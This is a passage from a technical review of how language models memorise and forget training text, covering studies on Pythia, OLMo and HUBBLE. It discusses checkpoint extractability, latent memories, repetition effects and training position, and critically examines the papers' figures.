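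They then prove a limit on what an attacker without that knowledge can learn. One run takes its first step on an example $v$ and its twin on $-v$. Both then take $k$ steps on random examples from the same normal distribution, ending at $\theta_k^+$ and $\theta_k^-$. For any learning rate between 0 and 1/2,

$$D_\alpha(\theta_k^+ \,\|\, \theta_k^-) \le \frac{2\alpha}{k}\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v.$$

$D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions of possible results are and is zero if they are identical. Its order $\alpha$ sets how much weight it gives to results that are far more likely in one run than in the other. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction, so $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$ is the squared size of $v$ relative to that spread. For one-dimensional data with standard deviation $\sigma$,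 this quantity is $v^2/\sigma^2$.

If $v$ equals two standard deviations and $\alpha$ is 2, the bound is $16/k$, or 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.0016 after 10,000. It is higher for more extreme examples, consistent with difficult images fading more slowly. (The paper's remark that forgetting never happens if $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v = 0$ contradicts the bound, which would then be zero.) Because the bound has to cover extremely low learning rates, it doesn't show how quickly forgetting happens at ordinary ones, where the divergence falls much faster. With $\eta = 0.1$, the exact divergence in this example is about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ after 100 steps.

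Jagielski and colleagues offer the theorem as intuition for their experiments, and warn that nobody can check whether real data fit its assumption of a normal distribution. The theorem also concerns what an attacker can infer, not what a model can reproduce. In the averaging example, the distance between the runs shrinks at the same rate whether or not the attacker knows the order of the data, and greedy decoding doesn't use that knowledge. Whether a model can still reproduce a string probably depends more on how later updates shrink or overwrite the change the string caused than on whether anyone could have predicted those updates.

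### One model and text it never trained on

Lesci and colleagues use difference-in-differences, so they don't need to train a twin model. Their control text comes from the Pile's validation set, which the Pythia developers never used for training, rather than from later in the training data.

A simpler estimate would subtract the held-out score from the batch's score at each later checkpoint. This works only if the two kinds of text are equally easy to predict. Lesci and colleagues, who studied the Pythia models trained on the version of the Pile without near-duplicates, point out that developers may remove duplicates from training text but not from validation text, which could make one easier to predict than the other. Comparing changes in score removes any constant difference in difficulty. It also usually reduces noise, because a sequence that is hard to predict before training tends to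 be hard afterwards. The assumption of equal improvement could still fail, for example if one group contained more program code.

Training on a batch had the largest immediate effect early in the run, and its size followed the learning rate. But by the end of the first epoch, at step 95,000, many batches no longer had a statistically detectable effect, and the most recent batches had the largest effects. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes each update store more of the current text and overwrite more of what came before.

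They also averaged the effect over all batches of the same age. It levelled off about 25,000 steps (52 billion tokens) after the model trained on a batch, and it was larger in larger models. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, had no detectable lasting effect. Because this estimate subtracts improvement on held-out text, it is better evidence than Tirumala and colleagues' baseline that larger models retain more. The oldest part of the curve deserves some caution because, by step 95,000, only batches from the first 15,000 steps can be 80,000 steps old, so the average at that age comes entirely from the start of the run.

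Memory faded in similar patterns across model sizes, and results from the 410-million-weight model predicted those from the 12-billion-weight model fairly well. The choice of score mattered more than size. When the score was the share of tokens ranked first instead of log-probability, most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-weight model was no longer detectable, and greedy decoding would probably not reveal it either.

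Pythia's checkpoints are also too far apart to show how memory fades at first. Lesci and colleagues group together all the text the model sees between two checkpoints, a span of 1,000 steps or about 2.1 billion tokens. When they measure "instantaneous memorisation", the model can therefore have last seen the text almost 1,000 steps earlier, and much of the fading may already have happened.

### Scoring old text with one checkpoint

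Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this early period more closely in *Train Smarter, Not Longer* to find out how long developers should wait before reusing a text. It is hard to measure how memory fades by comparing the model's loss on a sample when training first reaches it with its loss on the same sample later, because general improvement also lowers the later loss. Recording the loss on every sample throughout training also takes a lot of compute.

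They therefore use a procedure they call rollback. They take one checkpoint and go back through the training data, scoring text that the model trained on at different times in the past. They then compare these scores with the same checkpoint's average loss on a large amount of text that it hasn't trained on yet. If $\theta_t$ is the checkpoint and $x_{t-\tau}$ is text from $\tau$ tokens earlier, the gap is

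$$\Delta^R(\tau) = \ell_{\text{base}}(\theta_t) - \ell(\theta_t; x_{t-\tau}),$$

where $\ell_{\text{base}}$ is the average loss on unseen text. If the loss is 3.00 on unseen text and 2.95 on text from a billion tokens ago, the gap is 0.05. The same weights produce both scores, so the model's general ability at that checkpoint affects both and doesn't create a gap. The old and unseen text must be equally difficult on average, which a random order would ensure.

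This separation of memory from general improvement is incomplete. The model was less capable when it trained on older samples and may have stored them differently, which Zuo and colleagues acknowledge could affect the gap. They also have to smooth the curve because individual losses vary a great deal, and too much smoothing can hide its true shape.

In one experiment, a model with 100 million weights trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, with no repeats and a constant learning rate. The gap was largest for text from about 0.15 billion tokens earlier and fell quickly towards zero for older text, with most of the decline complete between 1 and 5 billion tokens. In a Pythia run, that range would be about 500 to 2,400 steps, so much of the decline would fall between neighbouring checkpoints. Surprisingly, the gap wasn't largest for the most recent text. Smoothing may explain part of this,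 if it averages the newest training text with text that the model hasn't trained on.

The curves from checkpoints between 20 and 500 billion tokens overlapped completely. Zuo and colleagues cautiously conclude that how strongly a model memorises individual tokens doesn't depend on how capable it is, if its design and optimiser settings stay the same. Lesci and colleagues found stronger immediate effects early in training, but they studied Pythia, whose learning rate fell over the run. The two results suggest that the learning rate matters more than the stage of training, although the experiments also differ in model size, data and method.

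If a model has almost completely forgotten a text, training on it again should help about as much as training on new text. Zuo and colleagues report that when they trained a model repeatedly on 4 billion tokens in the same order, so that it saw each text once every 4 billion tokens, its loss on held-out text fell as fast as it did with fresh data. When the set was small, the model soon overfitted. But the larger set was also more varied, so the longer interval may not be the only reason that repetition worked better.

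The rollback result comes from one small model. Zuo and colleagues expect larger models to forget more slowly, but did not test this. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) made a similar measurement in models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. They used each model's final weights to score its training batches again in their original order. The models predicted forgotten early batches about as well as text they had never trained on.

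Models did not always remember the most recent text best. In one run, Bergsma and colleagues cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The final model had its lowest loss on batches from before the cut, even though loss on new text kept falling after it. When they lowered the rate gradually to zero, the final model's loss also rose again for batches near the end of the run. Few later updates disturb what the model learned from the last batches, but the updates from those batches can be too small for the model to remember them well.

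Weight decay also affects how long a trace lasts. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay setting $\lambda$, the weights behave roughly like an average of past updates over the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or about 33,000 if $\eta$ is 0.0003 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Bergsma and colleagues found that the shape of the curve depends mainly on this number as a share of the whole run, and on how the learning rate changes. When these and the number of training tokens per weight matched, a model with 3.3 billion weights had a curve of almost the same shape as one with 111 million, although training the larger model used 1,000 times more compute.

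These averages don't fully explain the fading, because older updates lost influence faster than weight decay alone would predict. Bergsma and colleagues think this is because an update that helped with a batch becomes less useful as the other weights change. The rollback study's figure of 1 to 5 billion tokens may therefore depend on optimiser settings as well as model size, and may be quite different for larger models. Like the estimates for Pythia, these curves are averages, so they can hide a few well-remembered strings.

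## Which strings can be reproduced at each stage of a full training run

A model's average memory of a batch can stay level while the model becomes able to reproduce some strings in the batch and loses the ability to reproduce others. Researchers can see these changes only if they test the same strings at several checkpoints of one run. Most strings that the model can reproduce seem to last when researchers test a handful of checkpoints, but testing a hundred or more shows that the model can reproduce many of them only at some points in the run.

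### Seven checkpoints of Pythia

Biderman and colleagues studied whether an engineer could predict early in a training run which strings the finished model would reproduce. They tested for 32-extractable strings at seven checkpoints, spaced roughly evenly through the training of the Pythia models. They compared the checkpoints only on the first 23 million training sequences, about 16% of the run, which the models had already trained on by the earliest checkpoint.

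They treat the strings extractable at each checkpoint as a forecast of those extractable at the end of training, and report the forecast's precision and recall. Precision, or the survival rate, is the share of the checkpoint's extractable strings that are also extractable at the end. Recall is the share of the final set that was already extractable at the checkpoint. The table gives both for the model with 12 billion weights, and its last column is recall divided by precision.

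| Training completed | Extractable strings that are also extractable at the end (precision) | Final set already extractable (recall) | Number of extractable strings, relative to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% | 54% |
| 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% | 63% |
| 45% | 91.3% | 64.1% | 70% |
| 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% | 78% |
| 72% | 91.6% | 80.9% | 88% |
| 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% | 97% |

For every 100 strings that the model could complete at the first checkpoint, it could still complete about 92 at the end, plus another 92 that it had failed on earlier. The model had trained on all of these additional strings before the first test, so first exposure to them doesn't explain the later success. Some probably have further copies later in the Pile. Others may have become easier to complete as the model trained on near copies or as its predictions improved in general.

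The 12-billion-weight model trained on data without near-duplicates had almost the same precision (92.0%) and recall (52.3%) at its first checkpoint. Repetition could still be a cause, because that model trained on part of its data twice.

### What an early test can forecast

Suppose an engineer has a list of passages that the finished model must not reproduce, such as people's private details. If an early checkpoint reproduces one, the engineer can stop the run and lose only the money spent so far. A false alarm wastes the same amount. If the early test misses a passage, the engineer pays for the whole run and gets a model that may leak it. Biderman and colleagues therefore care more about recall than precision, but recall stays low until late in the run.

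The finished model could complete about 1.6% of all the strings tested. If that rate also holds for the first 23 million sequences, a recall of 50% means that about 0.8% of the strings that failed at the first checkpoint, or 80 in every 10,000, were extractable at the end, not half of them. A string that failed the early test was therefore about half as likely to be extractable at the end as an average string.

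Small models are even less useful for predicting which strings a large model will be able to complete. The 12-billion-weight Pythia could complete 95.6% of the strings that the fully trained 70-million-weight model could, but these made up only 19.7% of all the strings the larger model could complete. It could complete 88.4% of the strings that the 6.9-billion-weight model could, and these made up 79.5% of its total, but training the 6.9-billion-weight model takes more than half as much compute as training the larger one.

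Biderman and colleagues also asked which forecast is best for a given amount of compute, which they take to be proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Fully training a model with 1.4 billion weights takes about 12% as much compute as fully training the 12-billion-weight model, and its forecast has a recall of 55.4%. The first checkpoint of the larger model uses 16% and has a recall of 50.0%. The comparison is rough because the checkpoint's recall covers only the first 23 million sequences, but it agrees with their general finding that, above about 10% of the larger model's full training compute, the smallest model that can use all the available compute is the best predictor.

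An earlier draft of Biderman and colleagues' paper reported a much higher recall for partly trained checkpoints. They traced this to an error in their analysis code, and in the corrected version they conclude that neither small models nor early checkpoints give a reliable guarantee. Eichin and colleagues have since improved on forecasts based on a string's loss alone by breaking that loss down by training step and part of the model. The improvement is largest early in training and in larger models.

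### 112 checkpoints of OLMo

Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, tested many more checkpoints. They used the first 7-billion-weight OLMo, which Ai2 trained on about 2,455 billion tokens of the Dolma collection. From each of Dolma's 2,418 files, they took the first 64 tokens of the first 500 documents that were long enough. Removing duplicates left 1,205,572 strings. They tested these at 112 checkpoints, one before training and then one every 5,000 steps (22 billion tokens), again giving the model 32 tokens and checking the next 32.

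Of the strings, 44,559 (3.7%) were reproduced by at least one checkpoint. The final model reproduced 26,423 of these and failed on the rest, about 40%. Only 1,127 strings were reproduced by all 111 checkpoints after training began.

Leybzon and Kervadec call an unbroken run of checkpoints that reproduce a string a streak. The most common number of streaks per string was one, but most strings had between 15 and 20, so the model repeatedly lost and regained them. At the checkpoint three-quarters of the way through training, the model reproduced 24,687 strings. It had failed on 4,722 of these at the previous checkpoint, and it failed on 4,538 of them at the next. The model had reproduced all but 129 of the 4,722 gained strings at some earlier checkpoint, and it reproduced all but 102 of the 4,538 lost strings at some later one.

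Most of the strings that OLMo reproduced at some stages but not others were first reproduced early. Half of the final set had been reproduced at least once within the first 6% of training, or about 150 billion tokens. Leybzon and Kervadec could not find the order in which OLMo trained on its data, so an early reproduction can't be linked to a particular training step. If the order was random, the model would have reached only about 6% of the strings by then, and must have completed many strings before training on them.

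The strings that the model could reproduce earliest were also the most likely to stay reproducible. The first checkpoint, at step 5,000, reproduced 3,096 strings, and every checkpoint in the last 80% of training reproduced the same 1,503 of these (49%). For strings that the model could reproduce at the tenth checkpoint, the share was about 20%. Leybzon and Kervadec describe the early strings as crystallised in the weights. A simpler explanation may be that these strings are so common or predictable that the model can complete them after only 5,000 steps, and that they would stay easy to complete whatever happened later. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't vary when the model trains on a given string.

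### The apparent jump at the last checkpoint

Leybzon and Kervadec counted how many of the 26,423 strings in the final set each earlier checkpoint had reproduced. The count rises quickly in the first 20% of training, then slowly, until it jumps by 4,177 at the last checkpoint. It looks as if the model memorised a lot of text at the very end.

The jump comes from how the researchers chose the strings. If a model has an 80% chance of reproducing each of 1,000 strings at any checkpoint, independently of the other checkpoints, it reproduces about 800 at every checkpoint, and nothing changes during training. But if a researcher selects only the 800 or so strings reproduced at the last checkpoint, each earlier checkpoint will have reproduced only about 80% of those, or 640. A graph of the selected strings therefore stays at about 640 and rises to 800 at the end. Selecting the strings at any other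 checkpoint would put the peak there instead.

Leybzon and Kervadec tested this by choosing the strings at the 75% checkpoint instead. The count then rose by 4,722 at that checkpoint and fell by 4,538 at the next. They acknowledge that the last checkpoint is not special, and that choosing strings there also makes the final streaks seem to start unusually late. The total number of reproducible strings grew much more slowly, from 24,687 at the 75% checkpoint to 26,423 at the end, an average of about 60 per checkpoint.

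However, the paper's abstract describes memorisation rates as higher at the very end of training. It also tentatively suggests that developers place sensitive text in the middle of the run, where it describes the rates as lowest. The counts don't support this advice, because they measure how many strings from the whole collection a checkpoint can reproduce, not what happens to text the model trains on at that stage. Leybzon and Kervadec say that only an experiment that moves text to different points in the run could confirm the suggestion.

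### Losses that seven checkpoints miss

The Pythia and OLMo results agree closely if we compare only an early checkpoint with the final one, although the Pythia results suggest that most extractable strings last and the OLMo results suggest that many keep disappearing. Of the 3,096 strings that OLMo reproduced at step 5,000, it reproduced all but 188 at the end, or 94%, which is close to Pythia's 92%. About 1,400 of the strings reproduced at both points had failed at least once during the last 80% of training, and a study that tested only those two points would have missed these failures.

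High precision therefore shows that if a model could reproduce a string at one checkpoint, it could probably reproduce it at another, but not that the string was extractable throughout. If a developer releases the last checkpoint rather than one from 5,000 steps earlier, the set of extractable strings will be somewhat different, even if it is almost the same size.

Part of the difference between OLMo and Pythia probably comes from the models or their training data, because the number of checkpoints doesn't explain all of it. Around the 75% mark, OLMo lost 18% of its strings in 5,000 steps, while Pythia lost only 6% to 9% over much longer intervals. Leybzon and Kervadec repeated their analysis on the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia with 1,041,873 strings and 144 checkpoints, and found the same trends, but weaker.

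The exact-match test can also add to the turnover, because a slight shift between two nearly tied tokens can change whether a string passes. We would expect a string near this threshold to be lost and regained repeatedly, even if the model never forgot it and learned it again. If a model had an independent 80% chance of reproducing a string at each of 111 checkpoints, the string would have about 18 streaks on average, which is within the range that Leybzon and Kervadec found for most of their strings.

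Models keep some strings more reliably than others. Of the strings that OLMo reproduced at the 75% checkpoint, it went on to lose 49% of those it had just gained, but only 11% of those it had also reproduced at the previous checkpoint. If every string had the same independent chance of being reproduced, these two rates would be equal. There seem to be many strings that OLMo reproduces steadily and a smaller number near the threshold that account for much of the turnover. Pythia's memorisation scores also suggest that it reproduces many strings steadily. Biderman and colleagues found far more perfect scores than they would expect if the model had a constant chance of getting each token right, and they infer that the typical extractable string continues correctly well beyond 32 tokens.

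When Eichin and colleagues retested the strings listed for Pythia, using the same weights, the share that Pythia failed to reproduce was about as large as the share OLMo lost between neighbouring checkpoints. Some of the changes during training may therefore be equally slight.

Leybzon and Kervadec think the model had only slightly forgotten some strings but had lost others completely before regaining them. In one example of complete loss, the original text continues with a full stop and "With this, we have created a trusted client base", but at some checkpoints the model instead wrote "in the market" followed by an advertisement for data services. They find it hard to explain how the model could regain such a string without training on it again.

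But the two versions differ from the first generated token, so a near tie between the full stop and "in" could explain the whole difference. The outputs alone can't show whether there was a near tie, so a researcher would need to give each checkpoint the true text and compare the probabilities of its tokens. Leybzon and Kervadec tried more lenient measures, such as the number of character changes needed to correct the output, and the overall trends stayed the same. But these measures also compare generated texts, so they still count a switch at the first token as a large loss.

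### Latent memories

A model that fails to reproduce a string may still have kept enough information for a later checkpoint to reproduce it. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) call such strings latent memories in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They looked for them in Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, both of which have public data and checkpoints.

The researchers wanted strings that the models had trained on only once and could not easily guess. They took text from early in training on deduplicated data and kept only strings that a standard compression program shrank by less than 20%. They also removed strings that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text in the period they studied. To score an output, they gave the model 32 tokens, generated 64 more and counted the fewest tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to get the true continuation. A distance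 of 0 is an exact match, and one extra token adds only 1.

Between steps 10,000 and 43,000 of the Pythia run, the distances went up about as often as they went down, and their average showed no trend. Their spread didn't grow either, as it would have if each string had kept drifting from where it started. Duan and colleagues conclude that the model's memory of a string is largely stable after it first trains on that string, and that later training only makes the output fluctuate. But they also note that the vast majority of strings were not memorised at either of two neighbouring checkpoints. A flat average over mostly unlearned strings is weak evidence about the few the model did learn. Most of the fading after a training step may also be over before the first of these checkpoints.

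The main experiment used strings that appeared late, meaning their distance was above 50 at step 10,000 and fell below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. The researchers returned to the checkpoint at step 10,000 and made 200 altered copies of the model, each time adding to every weight a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with a size of 0.002. They kept the output closest to the true text.

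With the best of the 200 copies, the distances at step 10,000 fell to about the level that ordinary training had reached by step 19,000. The same noise had little effect on the later checkpoint. It also failed to recover strings the model had trained on but never reproduced in this period, and strings it hadn't trained on yet. These other strings had the same number of attempts, so keeping the best of 200 can't explain the result by itself. Duan and colleagues conclude that further training affects a memorised string the way random noise on the weights would.

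The paper shows its results only as histograms of distance and does not report what share of the latent strings the noise recovered. An earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024), used noise half as large and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, and gives no rate either. A distance below 10 allows several wrong tokens, so a successful recovery may not be word for word.

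### Stored, or only close to the threshold?

The recovery could have a less striking explanation. Duan and colleagues chose the latent strings already knowing that the model would soon come close to reproducing them. At the earlier checkpoint, the model already had a much lower loss on these strings than on the ones it never reproduced. Many of them were probably near the threshold at step 10,000, so a small change of almost any kind could push some of them over. The comparison strings were further away, so it is not surprising that they did not appear.

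Duan and colleagues also tried to recover the strings without changing the weights, by sampling 200 continuations at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the sampling is). None of the temperatures worked reliably. The strings may still have been close to the threshold, because sampling is a poor test for continuations of 64 tokens. Even if every correct token had a probability of 90%, sampling would reproduce the string only about once in 850 attempts. Changing the weights can make all 64 correct tokens the most probable at their positions, and greedy decoding then reproduces the whole string.

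A string may be close to the threshold because the model trained on it, so closeness doesn't rule out memory. The experiment lacks a comparison group of strings with equally low loss that the model never trained on. If noise recovered those strings just as often, low loss, whatever its source, would explain the result. If noise recovered only the trained strings, that would be much better evidence that their text had left something particular in the weights.

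The paper's examples make it harder to judge where the low loss comes from. One is an automatic reply from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system, and another is a website's disclaimer about product claims. The paper's earlier version also includes a Creative Commons copyright notice. All three are standard texts that occur in many slightly different forms, and a filter that removes 30-token matches leaves shorter shared passages in place. In the disclaimer example, the later checkpoints reproduced a stock phrase that the first had left out, but none of the three reproduced the site's own closing sentence about conflicts of interest. The model may have been getting better at writing disclaimers in general.

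### Strings that return during fine-tuning

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that ordinary training text can bring a string back, as artificially added random noise can. They fine-tuned finished models, mainly GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights), by training them further on a smaller dataset of Wikipedia passages. They had inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into these passages, each address once. After every tenth of the training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from unrelated web text and searched its output for the addresses.

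Some addresses appeared, vanished and appeared again at later checkpoints. Others first appeared well after the model had trained on them, which Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorisation. Late in training, this was more common than addresses appearing at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them. Part of this may be chance, because a fixed set of unrelated prompts can easily miss an address the model can produce.

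To test whether the later text mattered, the researchers took four addresses that had appeared late and repeated the training in between with different text, seven times for each address. The addresses appeared in only 36% of these trials. In a larger experiment, the researchers took 177 late addresses, removed any text containing the names in them from the intervening training, and retrained. Only 10 of the 177 (6%) appeared. Some of the rest would probably have gone missing whatever text was removed, since the four addresses failed to appear in most trials even when the replacement text was unrestricted. But the drop from 36% to 6% suggests that shared names are a large part of the reason late addresses appear.

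If a model trains on one person's address and later on other text with the same first name, the later text may strengthen part of the sequence directly. The address then comes partly from its original training step and partly from near copies, rather than being a hidden string that resurfaces by itself. Borkar and colleagues also found signs that closeness to the threshold matters. When they removed the addresses a model had revealed from its training data and fine-tuned it again from the start, new ones appeared. These were already more predictable to the original model than addresses that never appeared.

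The more recent *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of comparison that Duan and colleagues' study lacks. After further fine-tuning, a model that had once trained on pairs of names and email addresses gave the correct address for 63% of names, up from 42%. A matched model that had never trained on those pairs didn't improve, so the earlier training had left a trace that the 42% didn't fully reveal. Li and colleagues caution that a low score before fine-tuning shows neither that the information was gone nor that it was stored intact. They tested links between names and addresses, not long passages. The gains were also much weaker when the pairings were random, so the models probably relied partly on the regular way people form email addresses from their names.

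## Why some strings survive: repetition, position and model size

Most of the strings that a finished Pythia model can reproduce occur many times in its training data. Prashanth and colleagues sorted the 32-extractable strings from the Pythia models trained without near-duplicate documents into three kinds. They call a string recited if its continuation occurs at least six times in the Pile. It is reconstructed if it repeats a short unit or lists numbers that increase in equal steps. Any other extractable string is recollected.

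They set the threshold at six copies because the model's perplexity stops being informative at about that point. For rarer strings, perplexity clearly separates those the model can reproduce from those it can't. The perplexity gap is widest at six copies and almost disappears for heavily repeated strings. The table gives the number of each kind for the smallest and largest models.

| Kind | 70 million weights | 12 billion weights | Growth | Share of the larger model's total |
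|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times | 83.7% |
| Recollected | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times | 13.3% |
| Reconstructed | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times | 2.9% |
| All | 411,448 | 1,871,216 | 4.5 times | |

The shares here come from the paper's counts, because its percentages for the finished 12-billion-weight model (84.56%, 11.34% and 4.10%) don't match them. The error affects one of the paper's conclusions. Prashanth and colleagues report that the share of reconstructed strings rose suddenly in the last 14% of training, and conjecture that the model had a breakthrough in learning complex templates. But the share calculated from the counts fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.9%.

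The total grew 4.5 times between the two models, which hides much faster growth in recollected strings. These probably matter most for privacy because personal details rarely occur many times. Different factors also affect each of the three kinds. Additional copies make a rare string more likely to be extractable, but seem to make little difference to strings that already have six or more. A surprising prompt makes recited and recollected strings more likely to be reproduced, but not reconstructed ones. Prashanth and colleagues explain that an unusual prompt often comes before only one continuation, whereas a common one may begin many similar texts. When they forecast which strings a model would reproduce, using a separate forecast for each kind was more accurate overall than using one for all strings, although it gave many false alarms for recollected strings.

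The names describe the training data, not what happens inside the model. Many recollected strings are Bible verses or legal passages that occur two to five times in exactly that form but also exist in other translations or with different numbering. The model might have stored them after a few exposures or pieced them together from near copies. The share that it stored from a few exact copies is therefore probably below 13.3%.

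### Controlling the number of copies

The effect of repetition is hard to measure in ordinary text, because the texts that people copy most, such as licences, are often also easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, solve this by choosing at random how often each text occurs. They trained models in pairs, with a standard model trained on ordinary web text and a perturbed model trained on almost exactly the same text in the same order, with extra passages inserted. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion weights), two amounts of text (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions (standard and perturbed).

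The inserted texts include passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, court cases, conversations and test questions. For most sets of inserted texts, the researchers randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They placed each copy between two ordinary documents and never split it across training sequences. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, to keep the copy counts accurate. The copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training corpus. Three more models, each trained with only one type of inserted text, gave the same results as the model trained with all of them, so the different types don't seem to have interfered with one another.

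Texts with no copies serve as controls. In the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, one copy of a passage from a little-known book left almost no detectable trace. When one such passage and one control were picked at random, the inserted passage had the lower loss only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 56% for four copies, 73% for 16 and more than 99% for 64. Prashanth and colleagues found little benefit from copies beyond six, but in natural text the number of copies varies together with other properties. Here the number of copies was assigned at random, and the results suggest that further copies can matter a great deal.

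The 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted texts less well on nearly every test than the one trained on 100 billion, although both saw the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set, and advise developers to dilute sensitive text by training on more data.

Longer gaps between copies may explain much of this. If 64 copies are spread evenly, the model meets one about every 1.6 billion tokens in the shorter run and every 7.8 billion in the longer one. In Zuo and colleagues' small model, most fading occurred between 1 and 5 billion tokens after training on a text, so in the longer run the model might lose much of its memory of the text before the next copy arrived. The result doesn't establish that only relative frequency matters. If that were true, the model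 should remember a text slightly less well after 16 copies in 500 billion tokens than after four in 100 billion, since the rates are 0.032 and 0.040 copies per billion tokens.

### Why a trace may not produce an exact match

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each copy more precisely in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. Ai2 had trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, then on a final 50 billion. Banaei and colleagues repeated the final stage with extra documents in place of some of the original text, and used Ai2's own model as the twin. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random.

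The researchers then measured how much better their model predicted each document than Ai2's model did, and subtracted the same difference for the document's partner. This subtraction was essential because even arXiv papers that neither model had trained on in this stage gained 0.042 in log-probability per token, probably because most of the inserted text also came from arXiv. Training once on a paper added only another 0.023.

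The added gain was nearly proportional to the number of copies, rising from 0.023 for one copy to 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. Jagielski and colleagues also found that repetition slows forgetting, but here the researchers could measure how the effect at the end of training grew with each doubling of the number of copies.

Over a 32-token continuation, a gain of 0.023 per token makes the correct text about twice as probable, and a gain of 0.726 makes it about 12 billion times as probable. Even the larger gain may be too small to produce an exact match. If a model's loss on a passage is 2.5 per token, the probability of a 32-token continuation is $e^{-80}$, and 32 copies would raise it only to about $e^{-57}$. Loss can therefore reveal traces that tests of the model's output miss. In Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, repeating Wikipedia passages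 had a significant effect on loss at four copies, but not on exact matches until 16.

This also helps to explain why most repeated passages never become extractable, even though most extractable strings are repeated. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 correctly continued 100-token passages from its training data 0.2% of the time if they occurred once, 0.9% of the time if they occurred two to nine times and 2.8% of the time if they occurred at least ten times. The first figure is uncertain because only 86 of the 1,000 prompts came from passages that occurred once.

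### Text placed early or late

Wei and colleagues also trained six models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, inserting the extra texts during only one half or one quarter of the run. When they inserted the texts only in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them. Earlier checkpoints did, so the model had learned the texts and then lost them. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, the final model showed more memorisation than one trained with the copies spread across the whole run.

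Concentrating the copies in a quarter of the run also puts them closer together, which may explain some of the advantage over the model with evenly spread copies. It can't explain the difference between the first and last quarters, because the copies were equally close together in both. Wei and colleagues advise developers to put sensitive text early in training. Leybzon and Kervadec had said that their own advice on placement needed this kind of test.

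*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* also finds that OLMo 2 13B reproduced text from its cooldown significantly more often than earlier text, although the cooldown text had appeared fewer times in total. A cooldown is a relatively short phase that many developers use at the end of training, in which the learning rate falls towards zero and the mix of data usually changes. Because OLMo 2 13B's cooldown used a different mix of data from earlier training, some of the gap may come from the type of text rather than its position.

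The same study examined merged models, which developers make by averaging the weights of several trained models. A merged model often reproduced more training text than any of the models it was made from, even though its loss suggested less overfitting. This is surprising, since we might expect averaging to weaken the memory of text that only one of the models had memorised.

One possible explanation is that the models make different mistakes. Suppose two tokens in a continuation are difficult. The first model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, and the second gives them 0.60 and 0.40. Where a model gives the correct token 0.40, it gives a wrong token 0.45, so neither model reproduces the string. If merging averaged their probabilities, both correct tokens would have a probability of 0.50 and rank first. The string would become extractable, while the average loss on the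 two tokens would fall only from 0.71 to 0.69. Averaging weights doesn't exactly average probabilities, so the example shows only that a string can become extractable with little change in loss.

### The Poisson test

The first major study of position seemed to show that it made no difference. In the paper that introduced Pythia, Biderman and colleagues tested the first 64 tokens of every training sequence with the finished 12-billion-weight model and counted the extractable strings in each batch. If every sequence has the same small chance of being extractable wherever it occurs, the number $N$ in a batch should roughly follow a Poisson distribution:

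$$P(N=k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!},$$

where $\lambda$ is the average number per batch. The counts fitted this distribution extremely well, both for the model trained on the full Pile and for the one trained without near-duplicates. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation.

However, the test is poorly suited to finding an effect on rare strings. In the model trained without near-duplicates, about 84% of extractable strings are recited, meaning they have at least six copies. If six copies fall at random points in the run, the last one comes on average 86% of the way through. The model was therefore probably trained on such a string late in the run, even if the copy that Biderman and colleagues counted was in an early batch.

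The recollected strings would show an effect of position more clearly, but they make up fewer than two of the roughly 13 extractable strings in each batch. If their number per batch rose steadily to twice its starting value by the end of the run, the standard deviation of the total per batch would rise by less than half a percent, which would be hard to see on a plot that compares two distributions. Such a plot also ignores the order of the batches, so it would look the same if that order were reversed.

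Lesci and colleagues explain that this model's partial second pass over its data uses the same documents but splits them into different sequences. Some strings that the test assigns to an early batch may therefore have appeared again near the end of training, at a different position in a sequence.

### How the learning rate can hide forgetting

The final model may show little sign of when it trained on a string, even one that occurred only once. Banaei and colleagues compared documents inserted once at different points in the final stage of training OLMo 2 1B, and found that early and late insertions had similar effects on the final model. A researcher who tested only that model might conclude that it had forgotten nothing.

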